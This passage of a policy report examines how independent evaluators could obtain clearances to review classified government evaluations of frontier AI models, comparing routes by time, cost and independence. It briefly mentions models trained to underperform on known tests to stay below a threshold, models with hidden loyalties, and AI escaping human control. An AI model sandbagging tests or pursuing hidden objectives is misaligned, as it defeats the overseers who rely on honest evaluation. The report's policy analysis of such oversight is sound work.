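The charity benefits mainly because the government need already exists. The contractor probably also has security staff who can help with the forms. The vetting is no quicker, and the London grant would raise the same questions as before. The contractor is supposed to allow enough time for all this, but it may prefer a subcontractor that already has a clearance.

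The main contractor on a classified project needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor will see anything classified. A university without a clearance therefore couldn't win a classified evaluation contract and pass the classified testing to a cleared nonprofit.

If the charity wants to publish something about the work, it has to send its request through the contractor to the Air Force. The rule doesn't give the contractor a veto, but an unfriendly contractor could be slow to pass the request on, so the subcontract should set a deadline. The charity doesn't need permission to say that it has the contract and describe the subject in general terms, unless the subject is itself classified or the Air Force forbids it.

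The charity also can't take classified findings to another agency without permission. If its tests for the Air Force showed that a model could shut down power stations, it would need permission from the agency that controls the information before warning the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The charity should ask at the start how it could get that permission quickly.

### Working alone as a contractor's consultant

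A cleared contractor can hire a single reviewer rather than her whole organisation. It signs an agreement with her, pays her directly and requests her clearance as if she were an employee. If she works at METR, METR doesn't need a facility clearance, because it receives no classified information, so she has to wait only for her own clearance. MITRE brings in JASON's scientists this way.

Under section 117.10(m), an academic reviewer working through a cleared contractor can use classified information only on the contractor's premises or during authorised visits elsewhere, such as to the agency that owns the tests. She can't take Secret notes back to her university, even if it has an approved safe.

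The contractor must also use her services itself. It can hire her to assess whether its tests work, but not to write a review for METR. It probably couldn't pay METR for her time either, because the rule defines a consultant as an individual whom the contractor pays directly. If it did, METR would look like a subcontractor and need its own clearance. She would have to do the work as a second job, with METR's agreement, and couldn't tell her colleagues there what she found.

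According to DCSA's *FAQs*, a clearance generally lasts only while the person works continuously for the contractor and is likely to need access. If a consultant writes a critical report, the contractor might not renew her agreement, and her access would then end.

Academics who consult through their own companies may also need a facility clearance. Section 117.9(l) leaves the security agency to decide when a self-employed consultant needs to be considered for one, and gives no test. Under an older guide for security officers, *FSOs and Cleared Consultants* (2014), a consultant's firm had to become a subcontractor and get its own facility clearance if anyone else there also needed access.

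That guide predates the current rule. In *Will DCSA Interpret the Newly Codified NISPOM*, the law firm Tully Legal warned that one-person companies could now come under scrutiny, and asked whether a contract in a company's name still fits a definition that refers to an individual. A professor can avoid the question by signing in her own name. If she wants to use her company for tax or insurance reasons, the contractor should check with DCSA first.

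### When the contractor is the developer under review

The cleared contractor could be the company that built the model, because the NISPOM doesn't forbid a developer with a facility clearance from sponsoring its own reviewer. Section 117.17 sets the same conditions for every contractor, and none of them concerns the reviewer's independence. A contracting officer might still object to the conflict of interest.

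The developer would need a classified contract that the review helps it perform. The contract mentioned earlier, for a military intelligence network, would be suitable if the work included testing the model on secret data before analysts used it.

Some contracts may include no testing for an evaluator to do. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, noted that experimental and research contracts might not require tests or risk assessments, which she thought the Pentagon's frontier AI projects badly needed. An agency that agreed could add independent testing to a developer's contract, which would give the developer a reason to sponsor an evaluator's clearance.

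This arrangement probably wouldn't help a reviewer examine the NSA's benchmark. Developers can't show a reviewer classified tests they haven't seen themselves, and the NSA has a good reason to keep the tests from them. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold for covered frontier models.

Independence is the bigger problem. The developer would choose the evaluator, define the task, pay for it and decide whether to hire the evaluator again. METR takes no funding from frontier AI companies, so it would have to change that policy or find someone else to pay. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objected that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. Sponsorship would tie the evaluator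 even more closely to the developer, because its facility clearance would depend on its work for the company it was judging. If the developer ended the subcontract and the evaluator had no other classified work, DCSA could end the clearance too.

The developer could have a lot of money at stake. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that large technology companies were pitching ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts. A company trying to protect those contracts has an obvious reason to prefer a reassuring report.

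An evaluator working as a developer's subcontractor could also find itself in an awkward position over the developer's security. A subcontractor must tell DCSA if it learns that the main contractor may not be protecting classified information properly. Under section 117.8(c)(14), it must also tell the main contractor that it has made the report. The developer would therefore know that the evaluator had reported it, even while the evaluator was still working in its offices.

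The agency could reduce these problems by using the main contract to name the evaluator, fix the fee in advance, and require the evaluator to send its report to the agency and the developer at the same time. The contract could also bar the developer from dismissing the evaluator without the agency's consent. But an agency willing to do all this might as well hire the evaluator directly.

### Joining a research centre or national laboratory

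FFRDCs, UARCs and national laboratories don't usually sell AI models, and many already have the staff, secure rooms and computers for classified work. An agency can assign an evaluation to one of them under their existing long-term agreement. If the organisation lacks a particular skill, it can bring in an outsider who has it.

The NISPOM has no special procedure for working through a cleared organisation. A centre can hire a professor as a consultant, take on METR as a subcontractor or host a visitor who already has a clearance and a need-to-know. It requests any new clearance from DCSA or, at an Energy Department laboratory, from that department. A federal laboratory can also use a CRADA, in which case METR would pay its own staff. Otherwise the agency normally pays the outsider through the centre.

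The agency usually sets the question, and the centre decides how to answer it and writes the report. An outside expert should agree beforehand who will control her notes and whether the report will record any disagreement. Under section 117.16(a)(5), government staff who oversee a purchasing programme at a contractor's site keep control of their own work there. Outside experts have no equivalent protection, so they need a written agreement.

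### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos National Laboratory has already evaluated a frontier model with its developer, OpenAI, and published the results. The laboratory announced the project on 10 July 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). OpenAI said at the time that the project would examine how models such as GPT-4o could help people with physical tasks in a biology laboratory, including through vision and voice.

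*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 15 December 2025) reports a trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers split them at random into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had three days to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, make them produce proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin) and prepare a sample for testing. Anyone who failed could try once more.

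| Group | Finished at first attempt | Finished within two attempts | Test confirmed proinsulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Internet and o1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group did better, but by the end the difference was one person. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the model's effect. The researchers said the study was too small for statistically significant results and called it a pilot. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had stated more confidently that the findings showed ways AI could improve novices' skills.

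The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers suggested that developers could limit misuse by making models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. An evaluator who only asked the model written questions might not have thought of this safeguard.

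The study took 17 months from announcement to publication. Romero-Severson and colleagues accepted that nobody could repeat this kind of work for every new model, so they proposed running a few large studies and using the results to design quicker tests. The government would need these tests to learn anything similar about a covered frontier model in 30 days.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research programme, which is better than having the developer pay, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help. But all the authors worked at the laboratory, and nothing in the published study suggests that they used classified information. The study therefore shows that a laboratory can test a developer's model and publish the results, but not that it can bring an outside evaluator into a classified review.

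National laboratories have other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to develop AI models with industry. The laboratories also use commercial models. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, hundreds of scientists at laboratories around the country tried the latest ones on a single day to see how useful they were for research. A laboratory that hopes to build or use a company's next model isn't completely impartial when it reviews the current one.

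### The proposal to make FFRDCs the assessors

On 9 October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed giving FFRDCs a formal role under Executive Order 14409. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu named four suitable centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
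- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

Liu's main objection to the present system is that the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director then decides which models reach the threshold. No outsider can catch a mistake. The NSA could delay a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one and let its developer release it without the extra precautions. Liu also worries that developers will stay out of a voluntary scheme if they can't tell whether the government is testing everyone the same way.

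The four centres already have secure facilities, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

The full text of Liu's proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign the evaluation to one of the centres, and the developer would give that centre access. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. It would then send its sponsoring agency a classified report giving the model's result on each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

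Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, starting with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department's centres. Liu says these are rough guesses because the department doesn't publish how much staff time each centre gets.

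Liu also accepts that adding an assessor would take extra time, partly because more agencies would have to coordinate, but doesn't estimate how much. If the department took ten days to assign a model that the developer had already handed over, the centre would lose a third of its 30 days. The department could avoid this by giving each centre a standing assignment before any models arrived.

It is hard to judge how well the proposal would fit the government's procedure, because the procedure is secret. On 13 October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't released its framework. Outsiders don't know whether it already gives one of these centres a role.

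### Whether the centres would be independent

The centres would be reasonably independent of AI developers, which can't offer them much money, but much less independent of the government. All four have sponsors among the agencies responsible for carrying out the executive order. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. A centre that kept telling the NSA it was wrong would be criticising an important customer, or the department its customer belongs to.

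According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal rules require federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to act with "objectivity and independence", but also to disclose their activities fully to their sponsors. A centre could therefore give its sponsor an unwelcome answer, but it couldn't keep its work from the sponsor until it was ready to publish.

The proposed task is also narrow. A centre would check whether a model reached the threshold, but the agencies would still set that threshold. The centre might find that the NSA had scored a model wrongly, but its task would not include judging whether the NSA's standard was too lenient, which was what the university group wanted to know.

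Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but seems right to reply that they would still be better than an agency that checks its own work.

A separate report would leave a record, so if a centre found that a model exceeded the threshold and the NSA director decided otherwise, an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask why. At present there may be no second opinion. The centres' long-term agreements also give them more protection than an ordinary contractor has, because the contractor has to win its next job.

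A centre with a different sponsor would be more convincing. Liu considered CAISI but thought it had too little money and too few staff to finish evaluations in 30 days. Liu also thought the order was meant to keep authority with the national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department FFRDC that would evaluate AI models and could compete with industry for staff. It would at least answer to a different department from the NSA, but it doesn't exist yet.

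Liu's plan has no role for METR or the university group. Liu favours the centres partly because they have clearances and secure facilities that academics and ordinary contractors lack. Liu also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, but the suggested criteria include a record of contributing to critical infrastructure, which few evaluators have.

The centres might still need outside help, because people who are good at classified cyber work aren't necessarily good at drawing out everything a new model can do. MITRE could hire a few evaluators as consultants, as it does for JASON, and have them work on the benchmark with models that are already public. The evaluators would then already have their clearances when a developer handed over a new model.

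## Comparing the routes by time, cost and independence

An evaluator signs the same nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF 312), whether she joins MITRE as a consultant, advises an agency directly or works as a tester for a cleared nonprofit. It binds her for life, so she should understand it before she compares waiting times.

### What a cleared reviewer may publish

The signer promises never to give classified information to anyone the government hasn't authorised to have it. She stays bound after the project ends and her clearance lapses, unless the government releases her in writing. The promise covers classified information she hears or reads, even if it isn't marked, and some information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. If she breaks the promise, she can lose her clearance, and the government can claim any money she earned from the disclosure and may prosecute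 her.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets the Director of National Intelligence waive the nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, but an AI reviewer shouldn't expect a waiver. The officials who brief new signers should have the government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which contains the form and questions and answers about it. The reviewer can ask to read the booklet before signing.

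A cleared reviewer must still protect classified information after it leaks. If a newspaper printed the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, her uncleared colleagues could debate it freely, but she couldn't confirm it or point out a mistake.

SF 312 doesn't require her to show the government her drafts. The separate agreement for SCI does require this, for the rest of her life, if a draft might contain SCI or describes activities related to it. The government agrees to respond within 30 working days, or about six weeks. Some agencies have their own rules on prepublication review, and the courts have enforced them strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he hadn't submitted it for review, even though the government didn't claim that it contained classified information.

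The physicist Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, had a dispute of this kind with the Energy Department. He sent it his memoir manuscript, and it asked him to cut about a tenth of the text. Ford thought the cuts would ruin the book and that the material was already public. He published it in 2015 with only a few small changes, and the government took no public action against him. But Ford was 88 and didn't need anything from the department. A reviewer who wants access to next year's models would find it much harder to ignore the agency that provides that access.

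Her employer may also need the contracting officer's approval to publish even unclassified findings. The clause the Defense Department has long used exempts information that is already public and research that the officer has agreed in writing is fundamental. The contractor must ask at least ten business days before the planned release, but the officer has no deadline to answer. A nonprofit should check the wording in its own contract and try to negotiate a deadline.

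Organisational conflict-of-interest rules can limit what work a nonprofit takes on later. If it helps an agency write a benchmark, it may have to stay out of the competition to run that benchmark. If a developer pays it to test a model, an agency may doubt its judgement of that model. It could also learn one developer's secrets through government work and so have an unfair advantage when bidding to test a rival's model. Agencies can accept safeguards or grant waivers, but METR, which has staff in Anthropic's offices, should expect questions before it reviews a Claude model for the government.

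Uncleared reviewers aren't completely free to publish either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

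METR can also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed the five redactions in another of the company's risk reports. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. A reviewer of classified evidence has no right to publish such commentary unless she negotiates it.

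### The routes side by side

| Route | Who must agree | Likely time | Main cost | What the reviewer can see | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own facility clearance | A sponsor and the security agency | 10 to 16 months | Staff time for forms and security | Classified information needed for its contracts | The contracting agency |
| Limited facility clearance | The requesting agency, which must accept the risk, and the security agency | 10 to 16 months | Much the same, for a single task | One agency's information for that task | The requesting agency |
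| Direct agency appointment | The agency and usually the reviewer's employer | 6 to 12 months | Her time, and limits on her other work | The agency's own files, as needed | The agency |
| Consultancy to a cleared contractor | The contractor and DCSA | 6 to 8 months | Dependence on the contractor | What she needs for the contractor's work | The agency, and the contractor if her agreement allows it |
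| Review by an FFRDC | The sponsoring agency and the centre | Short with a standing assignment, otherwise unclear | The agency's money | The centre's staff see the evidence, but outsiders see it only if the centre brings them in | The sponsoring agency |
| Uncleared review under a private agreement | The developer | However long the contract takes | The evaluator's staff and computing | The developer's own material, but nothing classified | The developer, as far as the contract allows |

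The times are estimates for reviewers who have never held a clearance, and they don't include finding a willing agency or contractor. The estimate of 10 to 16 months for a facility clearance applies if testers start their own Secret cases only after the organisation is cleared. The 16-month figure includes 40 weeks for a review of foreign influence, though some reviews take longer.

A small nonprofit's costs depend mostly on its security officer. If the officer costs $160,000 a year and spends half her time on the clearance, the nonprofit pays $80,000 a year, not counting rent for a room or the price of a computer. That is modest compared with the cost of the reviews themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a basic private audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1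 million or more. Liu's plan for FFRDCs comes to roughly $1.5 million per evaluation after the first year.

The government can also interrupt a private review. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a June letter from the Commerce Department that ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. An evaluator that employed a Canadian tester would have had to take her off the work even if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans.

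### Three reviewers and what they should do

Suppose the NSA wants a network security professor to spend two weeks looking for flaws in its classified benchmark, and neither she nor her university has ever had a clearance. She should ask the NSA to appoint her as a consultant, because the university then needs no facility clearance and its trustees need not pass any resolutions. If a contractor runs the benchmark, joining that contractor might save some hiring time, but she would be working for the company whose tests she was criticising.

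Even so, two weeks of work could take most of a year to arrange. If her case started on 1 March 2027 and took the average time for industry applicants, she would be eligible for Secret information on 14 September or Top Secret on 30 October. The NSA should therefore first show her some unclassified sample questions, which may be enough for her to spot the problem. If she goes ahead and has a nearly finished paper on similar tests, she should publish it before her first classified briefing, because afterwards it would be harder to show that none of it came from the NSA.

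**A nonprofit that wants six reviewers ready for every major release** needs its own facility clearance and a standing contract that requires all six. A limited clearance would restrict it to one agency's narrowly defined task. Twelve major releases a year, with 30 days of government testing each, would add up to 360 days. Some testing periods would overlap, so the nonprofit might divide its reviewers into two teams of three.

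Government work is attractive because one contract could cover several developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers also give the centre versions with weaker safeguards, which help testers find out the worst a model could do. But developers take part voluntarily and an agency decides when to call on its contractors, so a clearance can't guarantee that the six will see every release.

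The nonprofit should therefore negotiate with the developers first and seek a clearance only if an agency offers the standing contract. It should ask the developers for enough time as well as access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now got days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. A six-person team could do little under those conditions, even with clearances.

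**An evaluator that exists to inform the public** should work under private agreements and stay uncleared. It should insist on at least the terms METR had, including the right to say that a developer has redacted something and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. It should also set a deadline for the developer's review.

A reviewer may also be able to keep its test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a collaboration in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The collaboration published its method but no score for the model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Before testing starts, a group that wants to inform the public should get a written agreement that it can publish the score.

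If the group finds that one of its conclusions depends on classified evidence, it should say so in its report and ask the agency for an unclassified summary, rather than get its whole staff cleared.

### Should evaluators seek clearances at all?

People want evaluators to have clearances for different reasons. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggested requiring clearances for auditors who examine the inner workings of highly capable models, because the flaws they find could show someone how to misuse a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a similar argument from Stein and others, who want public auditors with clearances to evaluate critical risks. In these proposals, the clearance mainly checks that auditors can keep a secret. Background checks and a strict contract could do much the same for a developer's own material, without an SF 312.

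A better reason is that outsiders can't check some of the most serious claims about AI without classified evidence. If the government announces that a model can't help anyone build a nuclear weapon, a physicist without a clearance has to take the government's word for it. Developers may need help too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, expects outside assessment to be particularly useful in classified areas where developers lack data or expertise.

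Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits, but they mention clearances only at the highest of their four proposed levels of assurance, where auditors could catch a well-resourced developer that was trying to deceive them. Even there, they write only that an audit "may require" clearances. They consider that level infeasible today. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. But their paper came out in January 2026, five months before Executive Order 14409 classified the cyber threshold. A reviewer who wants to check that threshold now needs classified evidence, even though the rest of a top-level audit is years away.

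The first argument against clearances concerns who decides what evaluators examine. RUSI warns that a narrow group is deciding access to frontier models on national security grounds, using criteria outsiders can't see, and that some evaluators have already moved their work closer to national security bodies. It contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can ask independent experts to evaluate models under a published law. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says people can't scrutinise the American benchmarks when both the framework and the government's evaluations are secret. A few cleared evaluators could check the benchmarks, but the public would still have to trust what they were allowed to say.

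Officials have little reason to sponsor a reviewer who would check whether a model secretly favours them, though they have good reason to look for one that favours its developer or a foreign state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes the risk of models with hidden objectives that favour whoever controls them. The foundation overstates its case by saying that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is inside the executive branch, since METR and others now have deep access to developers. But those evaluators can't inspect a model on a classified government network without a clearance, and the officials they would be investigating could refuse to sponsor them. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August whether independent experts would take part in its classified reviews, according to Campus Technology's *White House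 Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Staying uncleared doesn't make an evaluator independent, though. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The question is fair because the company controls the evidence and can redact the report. An evaluator who avoids clearances to stay free of the government may end up depending on a developer instead. Still, METR can tell readers that the best evidence is missing, and it can take its skills to another company without a lifelong duty to clear anything with a government.

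The value of a confidential review depends heavily on whether people who can't see the evidence can rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors routinely read confidential records and publish opinions that outsiders rely on. But financial auditors have agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators can't yet "verify" or "audit" such claims in the usual sense. The November assessment of Anthropic supports her argument, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers without access to such evidence can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

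Secrecy does less damage when a question has a definite answer. A cleared physicist can tell whether a model's bomb design would work, and other cleared physicists can check her. The NSA's benchmark gives a definite answer about whether a model breaks into a computer, but deciding how many break-ins make the model dangerous takes judgement.

Developers hold most of the important evidence about losing control of AI, the danger that many safety researchers worry about most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, and that tests on the finished model couldn't have caught it. The developer's monitoring and procedures matter too. A cleared tester given a nearly finished model for 30 days would see very little of this evidence, while an embedded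 evaluator without a clearance might see a lot of it.

Most evaluators are probably right not to seek clearances. The exceptions are people who know how to draw out a model's full capabilities and whose question depends on government evidence, especially about nuclear weapons or the cyber threshold. The field needs a few evaluators with clearances, but it would lose a lot if all its best critics got them.

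### A cleared team beside an uncleared one

A nonprofit could try to get both kinds of evidence by dividing its staff. Suppose an agency sponsors two of its ten testers for clearances. The other eight test a model under a private agreement and write a public report. The two cleared testers then compare that report with the agency's classified results and tell the agency what they think. Their eight colleagues learn only what the agency has approved for release.

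Companies do something similar during mergers, using "clean teams" that see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues describe these teams and also suggest splitting an audit among several auditors.

But the two can give secrets away without meaning to. If they return from the agency and suggest that the eight add a test on water treatment plants, everyone can guess what they have seen. If they usually approve reports within a day and then go quiet for a week, their colleagues will notice that too. The eight should therefore finish their tests and finalize their report before the two see any classified results.

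The executive director has to be cleared because she is the senior management official, but she doesn't have to read anything classified. If she reads the classified results, she shouldn't edit the public report. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether the two are doing a good job, and an agency may find it easy to win them over because nobody at their own organisation can supervise them.

The contract can also weaken the separation, because the Defense Department's publication clause applies to the whole contractor. The eight could need approval to publish unclassified information that came from the contract. The nonprofit could put the two in a separate legal body, or they could consult for MITRE as individuals. If they consulted as individuals, the nonprofit wouldn't need a facility clearance, but it also couldn't ask them what they had found.

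The public would learn more if the agency agreed beforehand to let the two announce, on a set date, whether the classified evidence supported the public report, contradicted it or didn't settle the matter. The agency would approve the wording of all three answers before anyone knew which was true, making it harder to block only the embarrassing one. It might still refuse, because a hostile government could learn from "contradicted" that the model was better or worse at hacking than publicly reported. And if the two announced a contradiction, the eight would know their report was wrong without knowing which part to correct.
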